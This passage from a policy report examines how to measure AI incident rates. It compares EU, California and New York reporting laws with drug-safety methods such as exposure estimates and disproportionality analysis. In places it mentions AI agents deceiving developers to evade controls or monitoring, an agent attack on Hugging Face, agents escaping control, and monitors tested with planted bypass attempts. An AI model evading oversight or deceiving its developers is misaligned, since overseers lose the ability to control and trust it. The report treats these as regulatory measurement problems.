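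The first was AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. The figures come from the annual breach reports of the telecoms company Verizon, which cover years ending in October. Recorded data breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 between 2024 and 2025, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the company was unknown for 892 of those 1,300, so the fall among large companies may not be real. About 96% of the incidents recorded at large companies in 2025 were successful breaches. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often, so the data probably leave out failed attacks, which make up most of the denominator. No source shows how many of the breaches involved AI.

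The second was investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that about one fraud victim in twenty complains to an official body or a consumer organisation. An analyst could measure exposure by the roughly 249 million American adults who are online, a number that hardly changes, in which case complaints per person rose by about half. The number of scam attempts would be a more useful denominator, but nobody knows it. If attempts had quadrupled, complaints per attempt would have fallen by more than 60%.

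Attackers also react to defences, so their success rate can rise even as the number of victims falls. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 10. A new filter then discourages the amateurs, leaving 200 attempts by skilled criminals, of which 8 succeed. The success rate has risen from 1% to 4%, although there are fewer victims. The rate is usually the best measure of safety for accidents, but for attacks an analyst also needs the number of victims, and should be wary of calling a rise in the rate a failure.

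### Companies that report more

Even with perfect exposure figures, incident counts would reflect differences in how likely incidents are to be reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident must pass through before it appears in a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and disclose it. The database must then collect the report and classify it as within scope.

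Small differences at each stage add up. Suppose 80% of one company's incidents pass each stage, and 60% of another's. The shares that reach the database are 0.8⁶ = 26% and 0.6⁶ = 4.7%, a difference of more than fivefold. This can easily reverse a ranking:

| | Company J | Company K |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents per million uses | 50 | 200 |
| Share that reaches the database | 26% | 4.7% |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 13 | 9 |

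Company K's system is four times as harmful as Company J's, yet J has the higher recorded rate. The ranking reverses whenever the less harmful system has the higher reporting rate and the gap in reporting is larger than the gap in harm.

Companies have a legal reason to be more like K. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that fear of lawsuits stops companies from documenting harm. McGregor, who founded AIID, points out that people who sue a company may be able to obtain its internal records, so a careful account of what went wrong could become evidence against it. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. A public ranking by incident count would add to the problem, because a company could improve its position by looking for harm less carefully.

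Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded cases from the overlap between two lists. Suppose AIID has 200 incidents for a company, AIM has 300, and 60 are in both. AIM then contains 30% of AIID's incidents. If it also contains 30% of all the company's incidents, the total is 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. This method assumes the lists are independent, but both databases rely on the news, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If news coverage raised the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimated total would fall to 500. Harm that no journalist hears about would be missing from both lists.

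An auditor with access to a company's logs could measure the share of harmful cases the company records more directly, by searching a random sample of uses for harm and checking how many of the harmful cases had been recorded. Analysts could then correct each company's internal count before comparing the counts.

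## Reporting laws: what AI rules collect and what drug safety rules add

Journalists hear about only some AI incidents, but governments can require companies to report them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that do this for some AI systems. None of these laws requires a company to say how much people use the system when it reports an incident, so the official counts will lack a denominator, as the news-based databases do. Drug makers, by contrast, have to estimate how many patients take their products.

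### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, mostly the large models behind chatbots and agents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how their providers can comply. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

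| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | High-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
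| Events | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, including security breaches under the code | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
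| Summaries | None required | None required | Yearly from 2027, anonymised | Yearly from 2028, anonymised |
| Usage figures in incident reports | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the EU dates in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those rules, and most of the Act has applied since August 2026. But companies probably have little to report under Article 73 yet, because it covers only high-risk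 systems. Some of their reports will go to the AI Office instead of national authorities, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a law firm's summary. The European Commission was still preparing guidance on what to report when it proposed the Omnibus.

The date for New York comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

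The laws cover very different events. Under the AI Act, a death that an AI system causes even indirectly is a serious incident, so a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could count. California and New York list four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury;
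- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would probably fit none of these. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might fit the fourth, but companies could reasonably disagree, and more cautious companies would report more such cases.

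The penalties may also make reporting depend on developer size. Every frontier developer has to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face civil penalties for failing to do so. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller developer risks less by not reporting, so its record could look cleaner than a larger competitor's.

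Outsiders won't be able to compare companies under the state laws, because the yearly reports will be anonymous. If California reports six incidents, readers won't know whether one company had all six, so public usage figures wouldn't help. The total will also depend on which reports the state's staff review. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can file reports, but the office only has to review those from developers. In the EU, Mengesha and colleagues note, nobody has to combine or publish the reports that reach different authorities.

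Federal law could change the counts again. A House draft from June and a Senate draft would both override state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Even without an override, California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own. New York would still get copies of the reports, but California might not, so California's count could fall even if the number of incidents did not.

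Regulators may already be able to ask for usage figures. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years with "all the information required by the office". The law lists ownership, addresses and contacts, but the wording might allow the office to add the number of users. The EU's criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk include the number of business users and registered end users, so the Commission already has a reason to want those figures.

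### How drug makers estimate exposure

Drug makers file periodic safety reports under E2C(R2), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the industry. In the EU, the default is a report every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In each report, the company has to estimate how many patients have used the drug, both since the last report and since launch, and explain its method. Where possible, the company breaks these figures down by age, sex, dose, region and the condition treated.

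Companies rarely know who takes their drugs, so they often start from sales. Suppose a company sells 73 million tablets in a year and the usual dose is one a day. Then

73 million tablets ÷ 1 tablet a day = 73 million patient-days

73 million ÷ 365 = 200,000 patient-years

This could mean 200,000 people taking the drug all year or about 2.4 million taking it for a month each, and sales figures alone don't show which. Prescription records do, and they also show patients' ages. Both sources overstate exposure if patients don't take all their tablets, and sales figures also include tablets that pharmacies haven't dispensed.

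Suppose doctors and patients report 300 cases of liver injury that year. That is 1.5 reports per 1,000 patient-years, but regulators would not call it the incidence of liver injury, because most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of cases were missing. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. The 300 reports could therefore represent very different numbers of cases:

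| Share of cases reported | Cases | Cases per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,667 | 8 |
| 6% | 5,000 | 25 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 75 |

Some of the reported injuries will also have had other causes. By comparison, if patients never swallowed a fifth of the tablets, the rate would be too low by only a fifth. Exposure is therefore not the least reliable part of the drug calculation, and AI regulators who collected usage figures would still need to know what share of incidents companies report.

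That share can be high. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7% of the total. A regulator could similarly take reports about chatbots from users, families and doctors as well as companies. But a bird strike is easier to recognise than a harmful conversation, so the share reported would probably still be much lower.

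### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators also have a method that needs no exposure figure. Disproportionality analysis tests whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. The same calculation works for a hypothetical chatbot, M:

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot M | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

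Self-harm accounts for 20% of the reports about M and 5% of those about other chatbots. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio:

(40 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 2,000) = 4

M's exposure cancels out of the ratio. If its use doubled with no change in safety or reporting, it would have 80 self-harm reports and 320 others, and the ratio would still be 4. The ratio also stays the same if M's users are only half as likely to report problems, as long as this applies equally to every kind of problem.

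Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), who developed the method for British drug reports, suggested looking for signals among drugs with at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test that makes chance an unlikely explanation. M would easily qualify. But the ratio shows only that M's reports have an unusual mix, and that mix can change for reasons unrelated to self-harm:

| What happens at M | Self-harm reports | Other reports | Ratio |
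|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 160 | 4 |
| A lawsuit prompts 80 more people to report past self-harm | 120 | 160 | 8.6 |
| A data leak brings 600 complaints about privacy | 40 | 760 | 1 |
| M fixes faults that caused 100 of the other reports | 40 | 60 | 8 |
| M becomes twice as harmful in every way | 80 | 320 | 4 |

Publicity about self-harm doubles the ratio even though the chatbot hasn't changed, and publicity about privacy hides the signal completely. M also looks worse when unrelated faults are fixed, while a general decline in safety leaves the ratio unchanged.

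A regulator could use the method to decide which complaints to read first, but not to rank deployers. News-based databases would be an especially risky source, because publicity largely determines what they contain. The method would work better on complaints that users send directly to companies, provided the companies sorted them into the same categories.

### Usage figures that deployers could report

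The drug guideline's most useful lesson for AI is that a rough exposure figure with a stated method is better than none. A deployer could report several, each suited to a different kind of harm:

| Unit | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users, by age group | Dependence and other harm that builds up in one person | Counts a minute of use the same as many hours |
| Conversations or messages | Harmful replies | One long conversation may carry more risk than many short ones |
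| Agent hours or tasks | Unauthorised actions, such as deleting files | Faster agents do more in an hour |
| Automated decisions, by sector | Wrongful rejections in hiring or lending | Hard to tell which decisions the AI influenced |

Where direct counts are missing, a model developer could estimate usage from its sales, as drug makers do. AI companies often charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text. If a developer sells 2 trillion tokens to companies that run customer-service chatbots, and an average conversation uses 4,000, its customers held about 500 million conversations. If the average is 8,000 tokens, the figure is 250 million. The developer can't see how many of those conversations ended in a decision about a refund or a loan, so the deployer has to report that. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no sales figures.

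The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly EU user numbers every six months. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to report from July 2027 how often they referred users to a crisis service. Those referrals could serve as a rough count of conversations about suicide. But a company could lower its apparent rate of harm by showing the crisis line too readily, since each needless referral would add to the denominator.

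Researchers have proposed going further. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests that governments collect data on the use of models and applications along with incidents. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes regular disclosures modelled on those of social media companies. In healthcare, Santoro wants exposure broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because an acceptable overall rate can hide a much worse one for a particular group.

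Governments have mostly focused on incidents alone, without usage figures. The American proposals that Wei and Heim list include "adverse event reporting" for AI, voluntary reporting through a federal standards agency, and a duty on government contractors to report serious incidents. Insurers may get usage figures sooner, because they can refuse to cover a company that won't provide them. Santoro reports that several insurers have already asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims, and expects companies that can demonstrate their safety with measurements to benefit from such pressure.

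### Trade secrets, privacy and small deployers

Companies may object that competitors could infer sales from usage figures. One answer is to publish usage only as ranges. Suppose deployer A records 60 incidents in 10 to 30 million conversations, and deployer B records 30 incidents in 1 to 3 million. A's rate is then 2 to 6 incidents per million conversations, and B's is 10 to 30. If both record the same share of their incidents, B has the higher rate wherever the true usage figures fall within those ranges. If B had recorded only 12 incidents, its rate would be 4 to 12, which overlaps with A's, so the ranges would not show which deployer had the higher rate.

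Bands are poorly suited to tracking trends because a deployer could triple its use without leaving its band. If its incidents also tripled, it would seem to have become more dangerous, even though its rate of incidents per use had not changed.

Confidential filing avoids this problem, since the regulator would have the exact figures. Both states already exempt incident reports from public-records laws, and usage figures could have the same protection. But the regulator could still reveal those figures by publishing exact rates. If a deployer's 60 incidents were public and the regulator gave its rate as exactly 3 per million, anyone could work out that the deployer had 20 million conversations. EuroMOMO would have had the same difficulty with P-scores. Rounding the rate or publishing a range would give some protection.

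User totals reveal little about any one person, though a regulator might need to withhold counts for very small groups, such as teenagers using a specialised medical chatbot. Finding out users' ages is a bigger privacy problem. A company that doesn't know its users' ages would have to ask for proof or guess from their conversations, and either would mean collecting sensitive information to improve a statistic. A survey of a sample of users might be accurate enough.

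Small deployers have a stronger objection, since a reporting system costs them more relative to their income. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended EU law gives special attention to small and medium-sized firms. NHTSA cited the burden on companies as one reason for not collecting mileage.

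Drug rules also exempt some companies from reporting. In the EU, makers of generic drugs usually don't have to file periodic safety reports, because they sell a known substance that other companies have already studied. This argument is weaker for a small deployer that runs a large developer's model, because a generic tablet works much like the original, but a chatbot's safety also depends on the deployer's instructions, filters and users. If every small deployer were exempt, nobody could tell whether small deployers as a group were more dangerous than large ones.

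A light reporting duty would probably be enough for small deployers. They could report a usage band once a year, which they could often work out from their developer's bills, and report serious incidents as they happen. The Digital Services Act makes a similar compromise by requiring small platforms to give their user numbers only when the authorities ask. More detailed usage figures from a deployer with three incidents a year would add little, because its incident rate would mostly reflect chance.

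### Catastrophes too rare to compare

Usage figures would do little to help regulators compare developers on the catastrophes that most concern California and New York. If two developers had equal use and one was twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, an analyst would need roughly 70 catastrophes between them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. At a combined rate of one a year, that would take about 70 years, and both companies would have replaced their models many times by then.

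A single catastrophe would show little about which of two developers was safer. If one has 90% of all use and both are equally dangerous per use, the first catastrophe has a 90% chance of involving the larger one. A record of no catastrophes is also weak evidence, since by the rule of three it is compatible with a true average of up to three catastrophes over the same amount of use.

It is also unclear what to divide the incident counts by. The chance that someone steals a model's weights depends on the developer's security and how much attackers want the model, and it may hardly change when the number of conversations doubles. An agent can escape control even if it is used only inside the company and has no customers.

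Regulators can learn more from investigating each catastrophe than from calculating how often catastrophes happen. To compare developers, they need more frequent events, such as agents' attempts to bypass monitoring. Developers could report these per million hours of agent use, including use inside the company. Wei and Heim count such near misses as incidents, but the state laws cover them only when a model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. To allow for differences in monitoring, a regulator could have each developer plant the same set of simulated attempts in its logs and report how many its monitors caught.
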